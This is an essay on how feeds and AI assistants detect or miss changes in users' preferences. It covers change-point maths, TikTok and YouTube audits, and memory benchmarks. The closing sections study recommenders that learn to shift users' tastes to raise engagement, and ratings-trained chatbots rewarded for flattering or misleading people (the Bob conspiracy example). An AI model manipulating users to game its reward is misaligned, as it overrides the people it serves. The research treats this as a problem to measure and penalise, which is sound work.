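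Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that average satisfaction can stay almost constant while each person's satisfaction changes. When they compared predicted and actual change for each person, they found an average underestimate of 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, stood by their original finding. Both sides can be right about the percentages, because most people did not underestimate change, but those who did outnumbered those who overestimated it. The average error is small, though, and the survey measured life satisfaction rather than preferences.

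People may also overestimate how stable others are. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents expected personality to change less than nearly everything else. In data on 166,971 people from four countries, it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* interprets people's forecasts about themselves more favorably. Its participants, aged 18 to 40, expected to stay as open and extraverted as they were, which roughly matches research on those ages. Most of the evidence for the illusion comes from Western samples, and Americans may be especially prone to it, according to Young (2021), in *We think we've changed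 more in the past than we will change*.

People can also be wrong about changes that have already happened. Over 13 years, participants in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* came to care more about a partner's status and resources, but on average they believed they had come to care less.

People can still report reliably what they want now. When a user tells an assistant "never suggest meat", the instruction is strong evidence of what she wants this month and weaker evidence of what she will want in the distant future. She may not think to revise it because she doesn't expect it to go out of date.

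### Forgetting old data

The simplest way for a system to keep up is to count old data for less. Suppose the delivery app keeps a running estimate *s* of the share of a customer's orders that contain meat, and updates it after each order:

$$s_t = \lambda\, s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, x_t$$

Here *x* is 1 if the new order contains meat and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how slowly the app discounts old orders. If a customer with 1,000 vegetarian orders switched entirely to meat, an app that weighted all her orders equally would need another 1,000 before its estimate reached one half. An app using λ would need 14 orders with λ at 0.95 and only four with λ at 0.8, but at 0.8 a single steak ordered for a visiting relative would raise the estimate to 20 percent.

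This method is appealing largely because it requires no theory of when people change, but it discounts old evidence at the same rate whether or not their preferences have changed. A customer whose tastes are stable gets worse predictions than her long history could support, and rare but important facts lose weight as quickly as trivial ones. If she ordered a nut-free birthday cake once a year, an app with λ at 0.8 would give that order almost no weight by the next birthday. The prototype by Shaikh and colleagues reduces this problem by giving each sentence in a profile its own rate of decay.

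### Looking for a break

Change-point detection uses the whole history until there is evidence of a break, and then relies mainly on what came after it. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a version that updates with every new observation. It tracks the run length *r*, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run either ends or grows by one:

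$$P(r_t \mid r_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } r_t = 0 \\ 1-H & \text{if } r_t = r_{t-1}+1 \end{cases}$$

*H* is the hazard rate, the chance of a change at each observation. If *H* is 1 percent, changes come once every 100 observations on average.

The algorithm keeps a probability for each possible run length. For example, it might assign 80 percent to "no change in the last 300 orders" and 15 percent to "a change three orders ago". When a new order arrives, the algorithm calculates how likely that order was under each run length, using only the orders within that run, and multiplies the run length's probability by that likelihood. It then assigns a share *H* of the result to the possibility that the run has just ended, moves the rest to a run length one order longer, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. To predict the next order, it averages the predictions from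 all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on share prices, the dates of coal-mining disasters, and measurements from a well that passed through different layers of rock. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with working out the same calculation independently, and uses it to choose between options whose payoffs can change suddenly.

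The method suits people less well than layers of rock. Adams and MacKay assume that the data after a break are unrelated to the data before it, but a vegetarian who dislikes coriander probably still dislikes it after she starts eating meat. They also assume that changes are abrupt, so someone who drifts from lentils to steak over two years may never produce a clear break. With a constant hazard rate, the method treats a person who became vegetarian last week as just as likely to change at the next order as one who has kept to the diet for ten years. The method allows the hazard rate to vary with the length of the run, but a designer would then need data on how it varies.

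### A worked example

Take a customer who orders meat 5 percent of the time, for guests or on a whim. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance at each order that she has changed, and that if she has, she orders meat 90 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the example considers only two possibilities: she is as she was, or she has changed. When she orders meat for the first time in a while, Bayes' theorem gives

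$$P(\text{changed} \mid \text{meat}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

The order is 18 times as likely if her preferences have changed, but such changes are so rare that the probability of one is still only 15.4 percent. Most fraud alarms are false for the same reason. Before the next order, the app allows a 1 percent chance that her preferences change in the meantime if they haven't already, which raises the probability to 16.2 percent. It then repeats the calculation.

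| What the app observes | Probability that she has changed |
|---|---|
| One meat order | 15% |
| Two in a row | 78% |
| Three in a row | 98% |
| One meat order, then a vegetarian one | 2% |
| One meat order just after a life event | 79% |

The last row uses the 17.5 percent from Li and colleagues as the starting probability instead of 1 percent. Knowing about the event then raises the probability of a change as much as a second meat order does. This overstates how much the app learns from the event, because 17.5 percent was the chance of large moves in several preferences out of six, and the chance for any particular one would be lower.

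For the vegetarian with a thousand meat-free orders, 5 percent and 1 percent are both far too high. If she has a one in a thousand chance of changing at each order, and a one in a thousand chance of ordering meat when she hasn't changed, a single steak brings the probability of change to 47 percent. The more consistent someone has been, the more strongly a departure suggests that something unusual has happened. But because the calculation includes only two possibilities, the app treats the steak as evidence that she changed her mind, when she may have been ordering dinner for her father.

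The full algorithm would also detect a change more slowly than in this example, because it doesn't know in advance what a changed customer will order. After a possible break, it has to learn her new tastes from scratch, so the first few surprising orders are weaker evidence of a change.

An explicit statement lets the system infer a change sooner. Suppose that 40 percent of customers who have started eating meat would tell the app so, while only 0.1 percent of the others would say it, as a joke, by mistake or because somebody else is typing. "I eat meat now" is then 400 times as likely from a customer who has changed as from one who hasn't. The statement alone raises the probability of a change from 1 percent to about 80 percent, and a statement that follows one meat order raises it to nearly 99 percent. Without the statement, a customer who orders once a week would have to order meat for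 two more weeks before the probability got that high.

Designers already treat explicit signals as stronger evidence. In building their profiles, Jiang and colleagues give a like or a comment twice the weight of a long look, and they require less evidence to infer a lasting preference when that evidence is explicit. Li and colleagues found that adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two recent AI models by 11 and 22 percentage points.

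### Quick responses and false alarms

An app that responds faster to real changes will also respond to more changes that never happened. Suppose that the app rewrites the customer's profile after a fixed number of meat orders in a row. With the figures from the example, the average waits are:

| Meat orders in a row before the app responds | Orders until it notices a real change | Orders until a false alarm if nothing has changed |
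|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1 | 20 |
| Two | 2.3 | 420 |
| Three | 3.7 | 8,420 |

Waiting for a second meat order is worthwhile here because it makes false alarms 21 times rarer and delays the response by little more than one order. Jiang and colleagues similarly treat isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible shift.

Inference is harder with real behaviour, because unusual orders, like fraud alarms, often share a cause. If the customer's father stays for a week, a rule that should misfire once in 8,420 orders may misfire on his first visit. Most choices are also weaker evidence than a vegetarian ordering steak. If someone who has lost interest in crime dramas picks a comedy 60 percent of the time, and someone who hasn't picks one 30 percent of the time, it takes eight comedies in a row to provide as much evidence as two steak orders.

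People also differ in how much they vary. A customer who orders meat 20 percent of the time, with no change in her preferences, would trigger the two-order rule about once every 30 orders instead of once every 420. The app could learn her rate and become more cautious, but then three meat orders in a row would raise the probability of change to only 54 percent, so the app would be slow to notice a real change. Whatever the threshold, people who vary more, like those in the kidney study, therefore get either more false alarms or slower recognition of real changes.

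How certain a system needs to be depends on what it does with its estimate. A feed can adjust its recommendations in proportion to the probability that a user who avoided meat now eats it. At 15 percent, it can add a couple of meat dishes to a long list and see whether she picks them. An assistant booking her a restaurant for tonight has to assume either that she eats meat or that she doesn't. If the system is deciding whether to delete "allergic to nuts" from its memory, even 98 percent confidence that the allergy is gone is far too low, because a mistake could put her in hospital.

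### Why a detected change has no author

Adams and MacKay's algorithm received only share returns from 1972 to 1975, which it could use to estimate when the market had become more or less volatile. The researchers themselves marked three events on their chart of the returns: the conviction of two men who had worked for President Nixon's re-election, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and Nixon's resignation.

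An app that detects a change in someone's orders is in the same position. It could split "changed" into genuine and induced change, give each a starting probability and compare them:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{orders})}{P(\text{induced} \mid \text{orders})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{induced})} \times \frac{P(\text{orders} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{orders} \mid \text{induced})}$$

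Both kinds of change can lead to the same orders, so the last fraction may equal 1, in which case the odds stay where they started. An app that starts with a two-thirds probability that such a change is genuine will still assign it two thirds after a hundred steak orders. Those orders make it almost certain that what she orders has changed, but they give the app no information about who caused the change.

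A history of promotions or pressure before the first steak would make it more likely that outside influence changed her preference, but her statement is weaker evidence on this question than it was before. A woman whose partner spent months persuading her may say "I eat meat now" as readily and sincerely as one who made up her own mind.

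## Feeds and assistants that keep serving outdated preferences

An outdated preference is one that a person no longer has but that a system still acts on. Some designers penalise change deliberately, but systems keep acting on many outdated preferences because of ordinary decisions about how a feed ranks items or how an assistant searches its notes. A delivery app may keep showing lentil dishes for months to a former vegetarian who now eats steak, even though nobody at the company cares whether she eats lentils.

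### How a feed falls behind

When a vegetarian starts eating meat, her long order history on a food app outweighs her few new orders unless the app discounts old data. Even then, the app learns mostly from how she responds to the dishes it shows her. Suppose it lists 20 dishes per visit and gives meat dishes 1% of the places. She will see a meat dish on fewer than one visit in five. Even if she orders meat whenever she sees it, more than four fifths of her orders will be vegetarian unless she uses the search box, and the app will estimate that she eats meat only occasionally.

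An old interest doesn't necessarily fade from a feed when the person stops watching videos about it. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had automated YouTube accounts watch 40 videos on one topic. Some accounts then did nothing but refresh the homepage 40 times. The topic's share of their recommendations did not fall, and if anything it rose. The average run took less than six hours, though, so the experiment would have missed a decline over weeks.

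Feeds also get far more evidence from what people watch than from what they say. A feed can record a watch time for every video someone plays, whereas giving feedback takes a decision and often a search through menus. Mozilla's study *Meager and inadequate* found that people who had only YouTube's own feedback controls used them about 37 times per 1,000 videos watched. If a feed gave a click on "dislike" the same weight as one completed video, the clicks would barely affect its recommendations.

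### Telling TikTok to stop

TikTok has told users that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. They ran TikTok's phone app on simulated Android devices, with software deciding what to watch, and used cooking, fitness and sports betting as the topics. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it was on topic.

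Each account began by searching for its topic and watching 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. The topic made up 44.5 percent of those videos for the cooking and betting accounts, and 38 percent for the fitness accounts. Accounts that skipped everything got 8.5 percent cooking, 1.5 percent fitness and 1.5 percent betting.

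The researchers cloned accounts to see what TikTok would have shown the same user if they had behaved differently. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about each video watched, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a test of this method, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

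In a first test, which covered only cooking, clones that kept watching cooking videos got a feed with 30.5 percent cooking. The share was 16 percent for clones that skipped the videos and 4.75 percent for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a feed with no personalisation.

The clones that pressed "Not Interested" had first watched each cooking video, and TikTok acted on the button presses rather than the viewing. So it doesn't simply ignore what people say in favour of what they watch. But these clones sent a much stronger signal than a person who objects twice and goes back to scrolling. They objected to every cooking video they recognised in a run of 200, even though TikTok places the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

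Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic, fifteen runs in all. Both signals reduced the unwanted topic over time. In most runs "Not Interested" reduced it more than skipping did, and in the rest the difference was not significant.

### When a topic comes back

In the last phase, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again, while matching accounts continued to reject it. The researchers counted a topic as having returned if the account that resumed watching got significantly more of it than its match. When accounts had rejected the topic by skipping, it returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. When they had used "Not Interested", it returned in at most two of the five runs for each topic.

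This is an easy standard to meet, because any feed that responds to watching at all should differ between an account that watches cooking and one that keeps refusing it. But the researchers also report that many of the feeds filled up with the old topic again.

Calling the return of rejected videos a "relapse" assumes that the user was trying to give something up. That fits a man who has sworn off gambling but watches a betting clip at midnight, and for him the returning videos feed a lapse. But someone may have rejected cooking videos while living in a hotel and want them again now that she has a kitchen. If her feed held her to the earlier rejection, it would also be serving an outdated preference. Both users send TikTok the same signal by watching to the end.

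The earlier rejection offers some help. Skipping can mean boredom, but pressing "Not Interested" is an explicit statement, and neither user has withdrawn it. It seems reasonable for a feed to require more watching to override that statement than to override a habit of skipping, and the audit's results are roughly what such a rule would produce. The stakes also differ, since a user can swipe past unwanted cooking videos, but betting videos could cost the man his savings. Betting did return least often after skipping, but the audit can't show why. TikTok restricts gambling content, so there may have been fewer betting videos to bring back.

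Unlike real users, the automated accounts also never liked a video, followed anyone or replaced the unwanted topic with a new interest, which might have helped to displace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results don't contradict users who find the button useless, because a reduction can be statistically significant and still be smaller than someone expected.

### Two audits of YouTube

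Two studies of YouTube in 2022 appear to disagree about whether its controls work. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their recommendations. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups in which pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. They then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Between December 2021 and June 2022 they collected almost 568 million recommendations, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos by hand, and a machine-learning model estimated the similarity of the rest.

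Liu and colleagues ran their automated accounts in August 2022. Each of 139 accounts watched videos from one kind of channel (alt-right, anti-religious, left-wing or right-wing) and then used one removal method 40 times. The table shows their results alongside Mozilla's, which Engadget reported for each control.

| Control | Real users: similar recommendations prevented | Automated accounts: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
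|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The columns measure different things. Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and kept using YouTube, so they may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The automated accounts objected to one topic up to 40 times and watched almost nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla also counted the recommendations that appear beside a playing video, where both studies found the controls less effective. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there, probably because those recommendations depend heavily on the video that is playing.

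These differences explain why Mozilla's figures are lower, but not why "Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. A single click on it may be a weak signal, with repeated clicks adding up. Blocking a channel works more directly, but it does not affect the topic's other channels. After the automated accounts had blocked channels 40 times, videos on the topic from channels they had not blocked still took up 16 to 24 percent of the homepage.

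Someone who works at it can therefore remove most of an old interest from YouTube's homepage, if they know how. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults and estimated that 44 percent of those who use YouTube did not know about the "Not interested" button. People who had used it rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel".

YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied to Mozilla that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She also said that Mozilla had not considered how the systems work, and that viewers can block a video or a channel. Mozilla researcher Jesse McCrosky told an interviewer that YouTube should "respect human autonomy and dignity" and listen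 to what people tell it, according to Deccan Herald.

Worry about echo chambers is a fair reason not to let one irritated click remove a whole side of politics, but not a good reason to keep showing cocktail recipes to someone who has stopped drinking. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which repeated use of "Not interested" cut anti-religious videos from 42 percent of the homepage to 2 percent. Even the narrower promise about channels was not fully reliable. Mozilla found that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4 percent of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1 percent after people had asked YouTube to stop recommending it. Some of those people may have searched for the channel and watched it again.

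### Assistants that miss a change

Users can tell an assistant that their preferences have changed, but they often mention only what has happened to them, leaving the assistant to infer how it affects what they want. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether AI models can make that inference. In one of its simulated histories, a restaurant owner goes through a breakup in September and tells the assistant that she finds stories and imagery comforting. Several upheavals follow, including a fire at the restaurant, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies, including a cinematic story of her walking to City Hall, which would have suited her in September, and one that gives her three things to do.

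The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. The researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. Models can therefore score below the 20 percent expected from random guessing, and ten of the 25 tested did. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent.

When the user's preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference. If errors were spread evenly, that reply would account for a quarter of them. Its share was higher for all 25 models, averaging 29.2 percent. This excess is small, and the models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their mistakes have some cause other than the old preference.

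Unlike the delivery app, these models do not seem to fail because old evidence outnumbers new. In about two thirds of the histories, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one. The conversations came in three sets, each written by a different model, and in two of those sets the tested models did worse when the new preference was the more frequent one. The passage of time doesn't explain the errors either. In a version where users had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, 47.7 percent of the errors were choices of the outdated reply.

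Li and colleagues tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied what the models could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
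| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing months of irrelevant chat did not help, so the models were not just losing the evidence in a long text. Stating the change helped, and a paraphrase that avoided the key words worked nearly as well, which suggests that the models were not merely matching vocabulary. The models did worse when they answered from their own notes than from the conversations, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed and why.

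The benchmark assumes that a life event leads to one correct new preference. For a sample of 60 questions, three people read the old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference. A majority picked the intended answer on 87 percent of the questions, but all three picked it on only 70 percent. A fire might make one person want a plan and another want more comfort. The researchers' own survey of real people also suggests that most events leave preferences largely unchanged. An assistant that revised its profile after every promotion or house move would score better on some of these questions but annoy many of its users.

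### Why finding the old notes is not enough

Reading months of conversation for every request is slow and expensive, so many assistants search for a few passages instead, usually ones that resemble the request. This works well for finding old statements of a preference, but poorly for finding the event that changed it. If the restaurant owner asks for encouragement, the search will find what she said about encouragement in September, but it may miss the conversation about the fire if she didn't mention encouragement there.

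Li and colleagues could measure this because they knew which conversation contained each event. A standard keyword search found that conversation for 18.5 percent of the questions, compared with 22.1 percent for random passages. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 percent when it received the search's ten top-ranked passages instead of the full history. The outdated reply's share of errors rose to between 37 and 47 percent across the models and search methods tested.

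Even when the search succeeds, a model may not act on what it finds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. In one, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers tested each scenario in three ways. For this one, they asked whether the user still cycles, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan on the premise that he does, and asked for help planning the week's commute without mentioning the cycling or the injury.

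The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 percent of the time overall. When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, such as where the user lives, it answered 92 percent of the direct questions correctly, handled 71 percent of the everyday requests, and rejected the false premise only 30 percent of the time. When the change had to be inferred through a chain of consequences, as with the leg and the bicycle, the three figures were 69, 55 and 14 percent.

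The results on false premises are less worrying for changes of mind than for facts. The test questions refer to "the user" in the third person. If the man himself asked for a maintenance plan because he cycles every day, his leg would most likely have healed, and an assistant that contradicted him would be relying on outdated information. A broken leg is also temporary. He may love cycling as much as ever, so the assistant should set that memory aside for a while rather than delete it.

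Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct and false-premise questions. Yet when it retrieved that evidence for a false-premise question, it still failed 99 percent of the time. The problem began when the new remark arrived and LightMem searched for related memories. It found the old memory in 60.5 percent of cases, but classified only 3.3 percent of those old memories as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store with the same standing as the new ones.

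### Storing the change itself

One remedy is to settle the conflict when the new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that compares each new remark with the memories it might affect, even indirectly. An injury, for example, prompts it to check memories about exercise and travel. It then either keeps each old memory, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. With the same small language model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, mostly through better answers to direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests that mentioned neither the old information nor the new, it succeeded only 32 to 43 percent of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

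*TRANSMEM* (2026) proposes storing each change of preference as a separate memory that records the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date the new preference took effect. For example, a user who liked short solo workouts may join a hiking group and come to prefer long outings with other people. A conventional memory could store "likes short solo workouts" and "enjoys group hikes" as unrelated facts, and a model asked to suggest exercise would have to infer which is current. The transition record links the two. When the user asks a question, the system first finds relevant facts and then follows any transition records connected to them.

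The researchers compared this system with other memory systems on two existing benchmarks, using two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen. It had the best overall score in every setting, by up to 4.84 points. In all four settings of one benchmark, it was also the best at applying preferences to a new situation, but it led in only two of the four on questions that asked for the latest preference. Removing the transitions and keeping only dated facts lowered the overall score each time, so the transitions contribute something beyond the dates.

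Recording why a preference changed is useful because the reason may later stop applying. If the vegetarian started eating meat because she was anaemic, an assistant that recorded this, and not just "eats meat", has grounds to check again once she recovers.

A transition record can help only if the system detects the transition. The system in *TRANSMEM* looks for a change only after several messages suggest one, so one stray remark doesn't rewrite the profile. But a woman who says "I eat meat now" once, and reasonably expects that to be enough, may have no transition on record until she says more, though the system does keep her message as an ordinary fact in the meantime. Changes that nobody states are even harder to handle. The note-taking models in HorizonBench were instructed to record changes and their causes, but their notes still made them less accurate.

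### What people can inspect, correct and reset

Most controls over feeds let people react to a recommendation or erase the behaviour behind it. TikTok users can mark videos "Not Interested", block keywords or refresh the whole feed. In 2022, YouTube's help centre listed options to remove particular videos and searches from a user's history, pause the history, or clear it and "start fresh" (Fortune, 2022). Mozilla criticised YouTube for offering few ways to state interests in advance, so that people must wait for an unwanted video before they can object.

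A user can check whether a video is still in her watch history, but she can't see what YouTube has inferred from it. Mozilla notes that YouTube doesn't publish how its recommender weighs different kinds of feedback. If she deletes ten cookery videos from her history and still sees recipes, she can't tell whether the recommender is using an eleventh that she forgot or something else she watched.

Resetting a feed is quick, but it discards every preference, so someone who has stopped gambling would lose the woodworking videos along with the betting ones. The reset may not last, since TikTok needed only 25 search results and some of the next 200 videos to fill almost half a feed with one topic. For a person prone to lapses, a clean feed could be worse than the old one, because the reset also erases their request not to see betting.

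Assistants are easier to correct than feeds because their memories can be readable sentences, and ChatGPT's users can tell it when one is out of date. *TRANSMEM* argues that any such system should let users inspect, correct and delete what it stores, since memories can go stale and other people can manipulate them. Deleting an entry may not be enough if the assistant also searches old conversations, where the vegetarian has mentioned her diet dozens of times. She would do better to keep the history and add a sentence stating what changed, but GPT-6 Astra still chose the wrong reply about half the time when given such a sentence.

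## Systems designed to resist changes in preference

A feed that relies on old data resists change by accident, but some researchers want recommenders to resist certain changes on purpose. They worry that a system rewarded for satisfying people can do better by making them easier to satisfy. Suppose a delivery app works with fifty steakhouses and two lentil kitchens, so a customer who loves steak finds something she likes more often than one who loves lentils. An app trained to maximise orders over a year would try many screen layouts and keep whichever led to more orders. These could include layouts that worked by gradually giving vegetarians a taste for steak, even if nobody at the company intended that.

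Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences may lead to more engagement than others. There may be more content to match them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The usual measures of engagement don't penalise changing a user's preferences, so a recommender could replace all of them and still score well if she kept clicking. The incentive to change preferences is strongest under reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a long period. A system that considers only the next click has less incentive to change people, though it may still do so as a side effect.

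### Penalising change

The 2022 method first forecasts how a new recommender would change people's preferences, before any real user sees it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each person's preferences at the next step from their history, and an assumed formula converts those preferences into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it show items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add that choice to the history and repeat. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures for each person.

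The designers then need a way to judge those futures. They can't list every bad change, so they list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all, which the researchers call "very crude". The other is the change they would expect if the recommender picked items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

To measure the distance from a safe shift, the method compares how much a person values what she chose with how much she would have valued it had her preferences followed the safe path:

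$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here *x* describes the item she chose at step *t*, *u* describes her preferences under the new recommender, and multiplying the two gives the item's value to her. Finally, the researchers train the recommender on a score that includes both safe shifts:

$$\text{score}_t = x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

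The first term rewards the recommender for choices that suit the person's current preferences. The other two reward it for choices that suit the preferences she started with and those she would have developed with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how strongly the recommender resists change.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check an estimate. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. These preferences started near 130 degrees and tended to drift towards ones that would make the expected feed more enjoyable. Users chose more consistently in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering them there. The table gives average totals over ten steps, with all three terms weighted equally.

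| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead moved users into one region of the circle. They engaged more than users of the other recommenders, with content that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this, but engagement fell by 30 percent, which a company might not accept. The higher total is weak evidence for the method, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total. A more useful result is that the penalty still worked when the recommender was trained only on the learned model of users, with a total of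 15.52 against 3.36 without the penalty. The researchers built the simulation to reward manipulation, so its results can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders manipulate users.

### How the penalty treats a convert

Suppose the vegetarian moves to a cattle farm, watches how the animals live, and decides after a year's thought that she had only ever objected to factory farming. The delivery app had nothing to do with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, she used to value lentils at 1 and steak at −1. The app's model predicts that with a random feed she would have softened slightly, to −0.8 for steak. In fact she now values steak at 1 and lentils at 0.2. With equal weights, the scores are:

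| Dish | Value to her now | By initial preferences | By predicted random-feed preferences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Steak | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The app scores selling her lentils much higher than selling her steak, although steak is worth five times as much to her. If both weights were below about 0.21, steak would score higher. But the app would then treat a customer it had manipulated into the same tastes in the same way, because the score depends on what she prefers and not on how she came to prefer it.

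Part of the problem is that the app forecasts her preferences with a model trained on data from other customers, few of whom moved to farms. She would have moved to the farm whatever the app showed her, so an accurate forecast of her preferences under a random feed would include her new taste for steak.

Suppose a recommender finds an article that a random feed would almost never have shown a user, and she changes her mind after reading it. Better forecasts would not help in this case, because the recommender influenced the change. That influence may also have been more useful to her than anything else in her feed. Whether it is legitimate is a question for philosophers of autonomy, and measuring the distance from a random feed doesn't answer it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that using it will penalise some harmless changes. They also reject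 a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what an AI system should aim at when a person's preferences can change. It models a person as moving between "cognitive states", each with its own way of scoring what the AI does, and the AI's actions can cause these moves. Standard training assumes a single, fixed set of scores. Because the scores still come from someone at a particular time, the training method determines which state's preferences count without anyone having decided it. A recommender that learns from clicks, for example, uses the person's preferences at the time of each click. Moving the person into a state where they click more raises its score, with no penalty for the influence, so assuming that preferences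 are fixed ends up rewarding the system for changing them.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out with a strong dislike of such content. He gives the AI 10 points for each step at which it does nothing and −100 for each at which it shows him a conspiracy theory. One exposure turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for more of the same and −100 for nothing. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Over ten steps, the totals are:

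| Who does the scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If Bob scores each step as it happens, the AI loses 100 points once and then collects 100 at every later step, so converting him gives a net gain from the third step onwards. If only his final opinion counts, there is a net gain even over a single step, because once converted he approves of the conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings to this final-opinion standard, because people rate a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

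They compare eight notions of what the AI should maximise:

| Notion | Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone |
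| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he is one |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on which set the designer picks |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to have; none may do worse than with no AI | Leaves him alone |

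Using initial preferences is meant to stop an AI from changing people, but it can also make the AI resist changes it did not cause. If Bob starts as a believer and later recovers by chance, the best action by this standard is to turn him back into a believer, against his current wishes. Retraining the system on his new preferences may not help, because a believer would ask to remain one.

The natural-shifts notion is related to the 2022 method, and it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though a poet's life would make him miserable. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. If the AI is judged by the preferences Derek would have had without it, its best course is to push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

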